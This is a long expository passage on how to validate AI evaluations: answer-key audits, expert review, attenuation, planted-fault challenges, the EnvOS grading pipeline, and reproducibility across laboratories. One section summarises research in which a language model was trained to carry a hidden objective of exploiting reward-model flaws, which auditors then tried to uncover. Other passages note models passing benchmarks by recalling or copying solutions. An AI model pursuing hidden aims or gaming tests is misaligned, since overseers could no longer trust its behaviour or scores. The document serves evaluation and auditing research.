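Reynolds now intends to estimate the effect and report its uncertainty, using the old figures only to plan the study's size. Reynolds had no results to fit the new rule to and explains the change openly, which should ease the suspicion that changing a registered rule can raise. Changing the rule was better than keeping a bad one for the sake of consistency.

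### Two AI pilots that limit their claims

Reynolds ran a first pilot of the benchmark with 18 test items on three language models, producing 54 outputs. Reynolds wrote the items and the expected answers, judged all the outputs alone, and counted 36 as fully successful. Reynolds acknowledges that the pilot was highly self-contained, treats it as a check that the procedure runs and can expose defects, and rules out using it to rank models or certify them as safe.

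The pilot was useful for exposing defects. One item contains two conflicting instructions, each naming a colour, followed by a request to follow "the previous instruction". The expected response was to ask for clarification or point out the ambiguity, but two of the three models named one colour and the third named the other. Reynolds had marked these outputs as failures of ability, but now thinks the answer key may be wrong, since a model that picks one reasonable reading isn't incapable. Reynolds left the key unchanged because revising it after seeing the outputs would fit it to the results. Other experts will instead judge the item without seeing the outputs.

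The pilot also tested whether a language model could replace the human judge. The first model judge agreed with Reynolds on 72% of the safety-risk labels, but always giving the most common label would have scored 80%. This judge missed all 11 outputs that Reynolds had labelled risky. A stronger judge agreed with 78% of the task-success labels, compared with 67% for always giving the most common one. But it never used the label "partial success", which Reynolds had given to 11 outputs. It would therefore have passed a threshold of 75% agreement without making one of the distinctions that the benchmark was supposed to make.

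The 54 outputs come from only 18 items, so Reynolds calculates the uncertainty by resampling items, not outputs. For task success, the first judge's kappa was 0.26, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.54, which is too wide to show whether the judge was better than chance.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, build limits on their claims into the protocol. Like the planted-fault challenge, it tests for faults that the authors planted, here in a simulated decision-making system with 24 components. The system's decisions determine which components it uses, so a rarely used component leaves little evidence of whether it works. The protocol gives a component no score when there isn't enough evidence. Across three levels of demand, 18 of 72 combinations of component and demand level went unscored. Counting those as "no fault found" would have made missing evidence look like good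 performance.

Zhu and Chang's main self-set threshold required the upper 95% confidence limit on the false-alarm rate, the share of healthy components that the protocol wrongly flags, to be no higher than 0.20. The protocol flagged none of the 20 components it could assess, which gives an upper limit of 0.139. One false alarm would have raised the limit to about 0.216, so the pilot could pass only if there were none. This was a fairly severe test of the narrow claim that the false-alarm rate is probably below 14% for components like these. They say that a count of zero doesn't mean the protocol never raises false alarms.

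They also publish a table of what someone may report, and may not infer, from each kind of result. For example, they may report that a run was "executed", but not that it was therefore a scientific success. A result that meets the 0.20 limit is labeled "safety confirmed", but this doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%. Each hypothesis gets its own verdict, and there is no overall pass, so a good result on an easy criterion can't hide a bad result on an important one.

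The label "safety confirmed" is unfortunate because it sounds much broader than the claim behind it, and people may repeat it without the table. Zhu and Chang warn that passing this check could create false assurance. They also call their 56 automated checks "independent validation", although a script in their own release runs them by recomputing the results from saved data. The script can catch calculation errors, but Zhu and Chang still chose the faults, the simulator and the thresholds.

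Other authors could adopt the idea of the table without the rest of the protocol. For the common kinds of threshold in a pilot, it might look like this:

| Threshold | What authors can say if they meet it | What they can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Enough teams finish | People can carry out the procedure under these conditions | The scores mean what the authors intend |
| Scorers agree | These scorers apply the rule fairly consistently, within the stated interval | The rule rewards the right answers, or new scorers would agree as well |
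| Enough correct verdicts on planted cases | These teams do better than guessing on these cases, if the interval excludes guessing | The teams would find unplanted faults |
| The upper limit on an error rate is low enough | The error rate is probably below that limit for similar cases | Errors never happen, or the limit holds elsewhere |
| A set of progression criteria | A full study looks practicable, with any changes listed | The full study will confirm the authors' claim |
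| Any of these, preregistered | The authors reported the threshold they had set beforehand | The threshold was demanding or relevant to the construct |

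## Checking scores against an outside criterion

The organisers of the planted-fault challenge could test their claim further by comparing the teams' scores with evidence that the organisers didn't produce. Other experts could check the answer key or judge the teams' explanations independently. The organisers could also look at how the teams perform on real audits, or wait to see which of the audited models cause problems later.

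Benchmark authors often don't check scores against an outside criterion. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts read the papers behind 445 benchmarks, and 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. This count is generous because it includes authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because the experts didn't always agree. For the 46 papers that two experts read, the average kappa was 0.524.

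### Errors in the answer key

The simplest check is to ask other experts whether the protocol's "correct" answers are correct. The usual statistic is the share of cases with errors, which can mislead if the experts checked only certain cases.

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 from 1,699 problems. Three software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI dropped those with serious flaws.

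OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers, that found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but that name doesn't appear in the description, so a model that solves the problem but calls its function something else fails.

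OpenAI found flaws in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 problems it audited. That is not an error rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362.

Choosing problems that a model often fails also makes an audit one-sided. The audit is likely to find tests that reject correct code, which make models look worse than they are, but likely to miss tests that accept bad code. A company that sells models has more reason to look for the first kind of error. However, OpenAI also reported evidence against its own models' scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone, and all three models OpenAI probed, including two from other companies, could reproduce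 details of some problems or their solutions from memory.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from another company, Scale AI. It then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working under a researcher's supervision judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of all public tasks. Software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

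This audit looked for errors in both directions. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The other broken tasks make up about a quarter of the benchmark and should be hard to pass honestly, yet the best model passed 80.3% of all tasks. Some models must therefore have guessed or already known what the tests required, unless the engineers were too strict in judging tasks broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

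The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports a similar result from one person with no apparent stake, who audited the whole set and found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

The research organisation Epoch AI found even more errors in FrontierMath, its own benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. After expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, Epoch AI commissioned second reviews of a random subsample and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

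The early subsample was random, so one-sided selection can't explain why its error rate was so low. The later review may have counted smaller mistakes, but the flags in May were for fatal errors, so the second reviewers probably missed many errors. Agreement among several experts is therefore weaker evidence that an answer key is correct than it seems.

OpenAI also had a stake in this benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and can see them with their solutions, apart from a holdout set. Epoch still published the corrections, even though doing so did not help its reputation. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch's posts, says that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar. If so, the errors affected estimates of a model's ability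 more than comparisons between models.

Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026), in *BioEVAL*, had a better way of choosing which cases to check, based on how models scored. Their bioengineering benchmark, with contributions from 22 research groups, included 380 multiple-choice questions. After testing the models, they selected the 40 questions with the highest and lowest accuracy, because a question that nearly every model gets right may contain a giveaway, and one that nearly every model gets wrong may have the wrong answer in the key. Experts from other groups in the project reviewed these questions without knowing whether models had scored high or low on each, and flagged 21 of them. Ye and colleagues left those 21 out of the reported results. The other 340 questions have had no such check, and the reviewers belonged to the project that produced the benchmark.

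A test can measure the wrong thing even after its answer key is corrected. Even with a flawless key, the planted-fault challenge wouldn't show whether the teams can find unplanned faults.

### Expert judgement of the same outputs

Experts can also judge the outputs without using the protocol's scoring rule. Researchers then compare the experts' verdicts with the protocol's, usually by the difference in pass rates, the percentage of agreement or a correlation.

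METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, has twice compared automated tests of code with human review. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The model passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged (added to the project's official version) without substantial further work. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and code that was hard to maintain.

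Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. None of the four had mergeable code, but with so few attempts, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 60%. The reviewers were also METR's own staff, not the people who decide what goes into these projects.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgment of project maintainers. Four maintainers, who decide which changes to merge in three of the benchmark's projects, reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They didn't know whether a human or an AI had written each change. After adjusting for inconsistency among the maintainers, METR found that the models' average score was about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the tests. METR estimates that about half of the changes that pass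 the tests would not be merged.

Some features of the study favoured the models. METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed automated tests and asked them to overlook any failure to write new ones. But the models had only one attempt, while human programmers usually get feedback and revise their work. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models are unable to write acceptable code, and newer models may do better.

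The meaning of the gap depends on what the score is used to claim. Maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which is a serious objection to any score based on the tests. They rejected others for their style, which counts against reading a score of 60% as "this model can resolve 60% of real issues", but not against the claim that the model writes working code.

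METR's and OpenAI's findings on how often the tests reject good code are not directly comparable. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem. OpenAI found flawed tests in most of the problems it audited, but it had picked problems that a model kept failing. It also asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether they had rejected a specific one. METR's result of one in 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

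Coding has tests that most programmers accept as relevant, but experts have less to go on when they judge long written reports. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) checked their own benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. The benchmark uses a language model to grade research reports written by AI systems, and its score is the average of four measures, two for content and two for citations. Five experts ranked the same reports by overall quality, with two experts for each comparison. The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of the 600 pairs of reports, and the benchmark's scores matched their rankings on 51.6%.

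Experts who agree so seldom are not very difficult to match, and the benchmark might still measure something other than what they value, so these figures don't show that it is nearly as good as an expert. The percentages also depend on how ties are treated. Hwang and colleagues counted a pair as a disagreement if only one expert called it a tie. They say half credit for such pairs raises the experts' agreement to 82.9%, but half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%, so they presumably used a more lenient rule.

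The benchmark's scores agreed with the experts' more closely across the six systems (rank correlation 0.40) than across individual reports (0.25). The system-level correlation rose to 0.70 when Hwang and colleagues left out Elicit, whose reports may have suffered from reformatting. A correlation that changes this much when one of six systems is removed is not very informative. Two unrelated rankings of six systems would produce a correlation of around 0.40 or higher about one time in five.

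Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. Hwang and colleagues found substantially higher agreement when they kept only three systems of clearly different quality. An author who wants a high figure could therefore get one by including a few very bad systems.

The choice of experts may matter too. The benchmark agreed with experts on 65.0% of pairs when the questions were in or near the experts' field, but on 57.3% when the experts had written the questions about topics they knew intimately. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a language model can stand in for a moderately expert judge but not for a deeply expert one. This is plausible, but the two groups had only 60 and 75 pairs, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

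### Unreliable criteria

Before METR could use its maintainers' judgments as a standard, it had to find out how consistent those judgments were. It gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that their own projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%.

Inconsistency like this makes a protocol look worse than it is, because no score can predict random variation in the criterion. When researchers use a correlation, a standard formula describes the effect, which statisticians call attenuation:

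r_observed = r_true × √(R_protocol × R_criterion)

Here r_true is the correlation researchers would find if they could measure both things without error. R_protocol and R_criterion are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no random error).

Suppose the organisers of the planted-fault challenge compare each team's score with its record of finding unplanted faults in public models. The true correlation is 0.80, and the scores have a reliability of 0.81. The table shows how the observed correlation depends on the reliability of the record.

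| Reliability of the record | Expected observed correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.36 | 0.43 |

A reliability of 0.36 would not be surprising if each team had audited only a few public models. The organisers might then see a correlation of 0.43 and decide that their protocol was mediocre, when most of the shortfall came from the unreliable record. They would also need about 40 teams for an 80% chance of telling the correlation apart from zero, compared with about 13 if the record were perfectly reliable.

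Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation. Campbell and Fiske re-examined two measures of courtesy, pupils' ratings and a word-association test, which had an observed correlation of 0.13. Dividing this by √(0.82 × 0.28) gives 0.27. Noise in the association test therefore explains part of the low correlation, but even error-free versions of the two measures would correlate only weakly.

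This correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same people score the challenge and judge the teams' records, their prejudices will affect both, so the observed correlation may already be too high, and the correction would inflate it further. Underestimating reliability also inflates the result, sometimes to an impossible value above 1. A corrected figure doesn't help someone who has to choose a team, because they have only the imperfect scores.

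METR made a simpler correction by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%. Without the adjustment, the average gap between test scores and the maintainers' acceptance rates would have been about 35 points instead of 24.

The adjustment assumes that inconsistency only leads maintainers to reject good code. If they also accepted 10% of bad changes by mistake, the share of good ones would be (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted score in this example could be from 43% to 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. These problems affect the size of the gap but are too small to eliminate it.

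### Performance in real use

Experts who judge an output are still predicting whether it would be useful. Researchers can compare systems more directly by giving them to different groups of people and measuring whether the group with the higher-scoring system does better at a real task. The statistic is the difference in results between the groups.

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, tried checking scores against an outside criterion long before there were language models. They usually evaluate a system on a test collection of documents, queries and a list of the documents that human judges consider relevant to each query. A system scores well if it ranks the relevant documents near the top. The test requires no users, so researchers can repeat it cheaply.

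Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, asked whether higher scores on standard tests of document ranking lead to better searches. They first found the ranking method that improved most on a baseline in the standard test. Then they had people use either that method or the baseline to find as many different answers to a question as they could. The large improvement in the test didn't produce a significant improvement for the users.

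Turpin and Hersh (2001), in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, looked at the queries that users had typed to find out why the better system had shown no benefit for them. It did rank relevant documents higher for those queries, so the test had measured ranking correctly. But users of the other system read further down the list and found enough relevant documents with little extra effort. This is a likelier explanation than a modest benefit that the study was too small to detect.

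The standard test was a valid measure of ranking but a poor guide to how much a system would help with the task studied. The result might have differed for people who look only at the first document, so a comparison with real use supports a claim about the particular users and tasks involved.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers took longer to finish their work when they used AI tools. The slowdown was surprising because, according to METR, the best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR thinks the findings of a later study, also from 2025, make the slowdown a little less surprising, because code that passes tests can still need a lot of work. In that study, METR's staff estimated that changes which had passed the tests would take another 26 minutes to fix on average, compared with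 the average of 1.3 hours the original programmers had needed for the whole task.

Results from real use can also mislead, because they depend on the users, their training and the rest of their work. The hour a programmer spends learning a new tool, for example, is not evidence that the benchmark overrated the model's coding. A disappointing trial can show that a score doesn't predict usefulness in one setting, but researchers need to do more work to find out whether the score or the setting is responsible.

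### Later outcomes

For an audit, the most relevant criterion may be whether serious faults later turn up in models the team called clean. Researchers can then calculate the team's sensitivity and specificity, using the later faults as the answer key. The accuracy of both statistics depends on how good the search for faults was.

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the teams caught 40 of the 50 faulty ones. Suppose the laboratory releases every model judged clean, and users notice three of the other ten faults in the first year. The teams' sensitivity then appears to be 40 out of 43, or 93%, instead of the true 80%, because nobody has discovered the other seven faults.

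The laboratory could correct this by inspecting a random sample of the 770 models judged clean. That would take a lot of work, because only 10 of them are faulty, so 100 inspections would find about one fault on average. The effort required is probably one reason people so rarely compare audits with later outcomes.

Acting on an audit's verdict can also remove the evidence that the verdict was correct. If a laboratory repairs a model after a warning and the model then causes no harm, someone who reads only the incident reports may count a correct warning as a false alarm. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to record what its inspectors found before the repair. Criterion data that take years to collect may arrive after everyone has stopped using the models and audit methods they concern.

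### Planted cases and the auditing game

Some constructs have no criterion that experts accept. For example, nobody can look up whether a released model has a hidden aim, or list all the faults it accidentally acquired in training. Researchers can plant a fault in a model to get at least one case with a known answer.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this carefully in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers and has flaws of its own. Marks and colleagues taught a language model about supposed flaws in reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then exploited others it had only learned about. This suggests that they had planted a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a few separate habits.

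Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim or how the training had worked. Three discovered the aim, by methods that included searching the training data, questioning the model in unusual ways and examining its internals. The fourth team could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data.

The game shows that people who don't know a model's aim can sometimes find it, even when the model doesn't simply state it. The answer key was better than most because Marks and colleagues had checked beforehand that the aim influenced the model's behaviour in situations outside its training.

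However, all four teams examined the same model, and its hidden aim may have been unusually easy or hard to find, so "three teams out of four" is not an estimate of how often auditors find hidden aims. The game also can't show how often the teams would report a hidden aim in a model that has none. The planted-fault challenge is better in this respect because half of its models have no planted fault.

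Success with planted aims might not carry over to aims that arise by accident. Marks and colleagues planted theirs partly through documents that described the supposed flaws, and a team with access to the training data could find those documents. An accidental aim might come from thousands of small rewards, with no document that mentions it. The planted aim was also strong and consistent, since the researchers needed it to be there. Accidental aims may be weaker or appear only in rare situations. Finally, researchers can plant only the kinds of aim they have thought of.

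The difference can be large even for simple faults, as Mahmud found with real and planted bugs in chip designs.

Failure on planted cases is probably better evidence about real cases than success is. If a team can't find a strong, consistent aim that left documents behind, there is little reason to expect it to find a faint one that left none. Planted cases are therefore good for rejecting audit methods, and for comparing them where the right answer is known.

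### Groups known to differ

Researchers can also compare groups that almost everyone expects to differ on the construct. In the planted-fault challenge, experienced auditors should score higher than people who have never audited a model. The statistic is usually the difference in average scores, or the chance that a randomly chosen auditor outscores a randomly chosen non-auditor. If the auditors do no better, either the protocol isn't measuring skill or their experience hasn't made them more skilled.

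A difference in the expected direction is weaker evidence, because the groups usually differ in other ways. Experienced teams may have more computing power or write more persuasive explanations. The same problem arises when the evidence for a benchmark is that newer models score higher than older ones. Newer models are better at most things, so they would score higher on almost any test, including one that measured the wrong ability.

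The comparison is more convincing if the groups are alike in other respects. The organisers could recruit experienced programmers, train half of them in auditing and give all of them the same tools and time. They should also avoid groups that are too far apart in skill. The organisers want to rank competent teams, and a protocol that separates experts from beginners may not be able to do that.

### Agreement between unlike measures

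If no single criterion is good enough, several imperfect ones can still be informative. Following Campbell and Fiske, researchers check whether very different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and whether they agree less with measures of other traits.

Similar methods can agree with one another without matching an outside criterion. Hwang and colleagues reran their benchmark with other language models as judges. The judges' overall scores correlated with one another at between 0.73 and 0.92, but each judge's rank correlation with the human experts' preferences was only between 0.22 and 0.31. The two statistics aren't on quite the same scale, but this accounts for only a small part of the difference. Adding more language models as judges would have made the scores look well supported without bringing them closer to what experts value.

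OpenAI reviewed SWE-Bench Pro twice, once with AI agents and once with human engineers. The two reviews reached similar totals, 27.4% and 34.1%, but they were not fully independent. Both covered only tasks flagged by the same filter, and the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion.

The planted-fault challenge's organisers could compare each team's score with how well the team predicts a model's behaviour on new questions after auditing it, and with how many faults it has reported in public models that the developers later confirmed. If the score measures skill at finding faults, it should correlate more strongly with these measures than with the team's computing budget or the quality of its writing. With only four teams, a correlation would have to reach 0.95 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level.

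## Testing with cases and laboratories the authors did not choose

Outsiders can test a protocol on new cases to see whether it works on material its authors didn't pick. They can also run it on the old cases in their own laboratory to see whether the written instructions are enough to reproduce the authors' result. It is best to make these changes one at a time, because if the cases and the laboratory both change and the score falls, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

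In the planted-fault challenge, another group could plant its own faults in new models, and the organisers could then run the challenge as before. If the teams had been recognising traces of the organisers' method of planting faults, their scores should fall. Success still wouldn't show that the teams can find faults that nobody planted.

### Corrupted records in EnvOS

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing AI agents in software that changes while they work. In one task, an agent has to book a clinic appointment, but a session's location changes after the agent has seen it. The AI model Claude Opus 5 failed all 16 attempts when the software didn't show the change, and succeeded in 15 of 16 when it displayed the new location.

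These figures depend on the grading. EnvOS saves a record of each attempt, and a pipeline of several programs uses the record to determine whether the attempt was valid and whether the agent succeeded. Kadu and colleagues tested the pipeline with corrupted records and, as controls, valid records that it should accept. In one corrupted record, the location changes before the agent has seen the old location. That attempt shouldn't count, because the agent never had outdated information.

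In an early test with 11 cases of their own, the grading met every expectation. It met eight of ten in the next test. Kadu and colleagues had sealed those ten cases against changes, but someone had read the file before the run, so they don't call the result blind. Five larger tests followed:

| Who devised the cases | What they could see | Who altered the records | Corruptions caught | Accepted as clean | No verdict | Controls accepted |
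|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | All the code | GPT-6 | 14 of 18 | 4 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| The authors | Everything | The authors | 16 of 19 | 3 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| The authors again | Everything, including earlier misses | The authors | 8 of 15 | 7 | 0 | 9 of 9 |
| GPT-6 in a new chat | Extracts from the rules and the file format | The authors | 24 of 26 | 0 | 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini | The same, plus 15 sample records | Gemini | 25 of 39 | 12 | 2 | 13 of 16 |

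For the test in the top row, Kadu and colleagues told GPT-6 which kinds of fault to include. The Claude agents that had helped write the pipeline didn't see the cases before the run. One of the four misses was a record in which the agent made its booking before the location changed, so the attempt never tested how the agent would react to the change.

The result also depended on which program did the checking. One program rejected none of the 18 corruptions because it reused the verdicts stored in the records, which the corruptions had not changed. Before this test, its agreement with those verdicts might have looked reassuring.

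The authors' two sets of cases show how much a catch rate depends on the choice of cases. In the earlier set, the pipeline missed faults such as a truncated list of actions. The authors then built 15 new corruptions, including several variants of the missed faults, and the unchanged pipeline's catch rate fell from 84% to 53%. Another of their programs caught all 15, but they don't treat this as an unbiased estimate of its catch rate, because they already knew the kinds of fault when they built the cases.

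In the next test, GPT-6 specified 56 cases without seeing the code, the paper or any earlier case. Kadu and colleagues then built the records. They dropped 18 cases because no saved attempt fitted the specification, and two more because a separate GPT-6 chat judged that the records didn't match their specifications. The remaining cases included 26 corruptions. Only six of these came from the clinic task, and the other 20 came from a task about approving insurance claims.

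The pipeline accepted none of the 26 corrupted records as clean. In two cases it gave no verdict because a missing file stopped one of its programs, which is better than accepting a bad record but doesn't count as detecting one. Even if the 26 were a random sample of possible corruptions, zero false acceptances would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

Google's Gemini had more control over the last set. It devised the cases, chose the expected verdicts and wrote the program that altered the records. Kadu and colleagues ran the program without reading it. The pipeline accepted 12 of the 39 corruptions as clean and rejected 3 of the 16 controls.

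### Who was right about the disputed cases?

After scoring Gemini's set, Kadu and colleagues disputed 19 of its expected verdicts, 10 for corruptions and 9 for controls. The pipeline had accepted all 10 disputed corruptions as clean, and the 9 disputed controls included the 3 it had rejected. They therefore disputed most of the cases that counted against their pipeline and none of the corruptions it had caught.

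This looks suspicious, but readers can check many of the objections. One supposed corruption is identical to the original record, so there was nothing to catch. Six others change only a value that the pipeline recalculates or must ignore under the rules. Someone could still argue that a grading system should report a stored verdict that contradicts the evidence, even if it can work out the right verdict itself.

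Without the disputed cases, the pipeline caught 25 of 29 corruptions, accepted 2 as clean and gave no verdict on the other 2. It also accepted all seven remaining controls. Its catch rate was 86%, compared with 64% on Gemini's full set and 92% on the set that GPT-6 designed from the rules. Most of the apparent drop depends on who was right about ten disputed cases. Kadu and colleagues were right to keep the original figures as their main result, because they wrote their objections after seeing the scores. A judgment from a referee who didn't know which cases the pipeline had missed would have been more convincing.

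The two sets may also differ in difficulty. Kadu and colleagues ran short, simple checking programs on both, which caught 4 of the 26 corruptions designed from the rules and 4 of Gemini's 39. By this rough comparison, Gemini's set may have been slightly harder. But the simple programs read only part of each record, and most of Gemini's corruptions changed a single field that the full pipeline is designed to read, so those should have been easy for the pipeline to catch.

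Gemini is no substitute for an independent research team either. Kadu and colleagues chose its instructions, the rule extracts and the sample records, and Gemini based all its cases for each task on a single record. They had also used the same Gemini model as a test subject elsewhere in the project. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may suggest similar faults. Professional developers of such software might have thought of others.

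### New patients in the PhysioNet Challenge

The 2025 PhysioNet Challenge used new data on a larger scale. Reyna, Koscova and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*, invited teams to write programs that identify people with Chagas disease from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Blood tests can detect Chagas, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, but many areas can't test everyone, so a program could help decide whom to test.

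Each program ranked patients by how likely they were to be infected. Its score was the share of infected patients in the top 5% of the ranking. The organisers chose 5% because they estimated that many places in Brazil could test about 5% of people. A random ranking would score 0.05. The organisers received entries from 111 teams and ran the programs on data the teams couldn't see.

About 204 of every 10,000 people in each hidden dataset were infected. The table converts the median scores into how many of these infected people a typical program would find.

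| Hidden data | Median score | Infected people found among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| REDS-II, validation set | 0.279 | 57 |
| REDS-II, test set | 0.275 | 56 |
| SaMi-Trop 3 | 0.236 | 48 |
| ELSA-Brasil | 0.100 | 20 |
| Random choice, for comparison | 0.050 | 10 |

In the official phase, teams could have up to ten entries scored on the validation set, so they might have picked programs that happened to suit it. This seems to have had little effect, because the median barely changed on other recordings from the same source. That inference assumes the two sets contain different patients. The median fell sharply only when the source changed.

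The programs may have learned quirks of particular ECG machines, which could explain part of the fall. The SaMi-Trop 3 data came from similar patients but different machines, and the median there was 15% lower than on the validation set. ELSA-Brasil also had different machines, but more of its patients had no symptoms, and the median was 64% lower. If the machines mattered about equally in both datasets, most of the fall on ELSA-Brasil was due to the difference in patients. ECGs from infected people without symptoms may contain less evidence of the disease, so even an ideal program might do worse on them.

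The result shows that a program's score on one group of patients is a poor guide to its usefulness for another. It doesn't show that the programs were badly made. The three highest-ranked programs still scored between 0.118 and 0.129 on ELSA-Brasil, about two and a half times the score expected from choosing at random.

Reyna and colleagues consider ELSA-Brasil the closest match to a national screening campaign. If they had used only REDS-II, readers would have expected such a campaign to find almost three times as many infected people as the ELSA-Brasil result suggests. The organisers deserve credit for including several hidden sources, which exposed this problem.

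However, the final ranking used the average of the three test sets, so the most relevant one counted for only a third. The third-place entry did best of the top three on ELSA-Brasil. But that dataset has only about 280 infected people, and the top three differ by at most three patients, which is too few to say which would be best for screening.

The way the organisers prepared the data may also have affected the comparison. REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3 had a far higher proportion of infected patients than the general population. To bring the rate down to 2%, the organisers made many slightly altered copies of the recordings from uninfected people. In the REDS-II test set, about 280 such recordings became more than 13,000. ELSA-Brasil didn't need this adjustment. Although the data were new, the organisers chose every dataset and the scoring rule, so the validation was not independent of them.

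### How much laboratories differ

If a second laboratory runs the same protocol on the same system and gets a different score, the difference may be due to chance. ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, defines repeatability as how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a measurement under the same conditions, and reproducibility as how closely they agree when different laboratories use the same method.

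Results from different laboratories vary more because each laboratory has its own consistent error in addition to random variation between runs. One might use a slightly more lenient grader, for example. The variances add:

σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

Here σ_r is the standard deviation of repeated runs in one laboratory, σ_L is the standard deviation across laboratories of each laboratory's consistent error, and σ_R is the standard deviation of single results from different laboratories.

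Suppose σ_L is 6 points and σ_r is 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Then σ_R is √(36 + 9), or about 6.7. The difference between two laboratories' results has a standard deviation of √2 × 6.7, or about 9.5. 95% of such differences are smaller than 1.96 × 9.5, or about 19 points. One laboratory could therefore report 70% and another 52% for the same system even if neither made a mistake.

More runs don't help much, because they reduce only the random part:

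| Runs that each laboratory averages | 95% margin of error a laboratory would calculate from its own runs | Difference two laboratories could easily show for the same system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.9 points | 19 points |
| 4 | ±2.9 points | 17 points |
| 25 | ±1.2 points | 17 points |

A laboratory that had averaged 25 runs might claim to know the score to within about a point, although another laboratory could easily get a result 15 points away. Adding laboratories is more useful than adding runs, since the average of single results from five laboratories would have a standard error of 3 points.

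Nobody knows σ_L until several laboratories have tried the protocol, and even then the estimate is rough. If eight laboratories' averages had an observed standard deviation of 6 points, the true value could be from about 4 to 12.

The planted-fault challenge would vary even more, because it has only 20 models. If teams are right 80% of the time, chance alone gives the percentage of correct verdicts a standard deviation of about 9 points. With another 6 points for differences between laboratories, two runs could differ by 30 points, so if a second group got 10 correct verdicts instead of 16, the organisers could still reasonably blame chance. For the same reason, a second result of 16 would do little to confirm the first.

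### Joint tests by AI institutes

Government bodies have begun running AI evaluations together. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network that started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since been renamed. In its pilot exercise, members tested a model and documented their methods so that they could discuss how the differences affected the results. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the network also tested the model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect.

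The next exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A third exercise covered AI agents, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that three members ran its cybersecurity tests.

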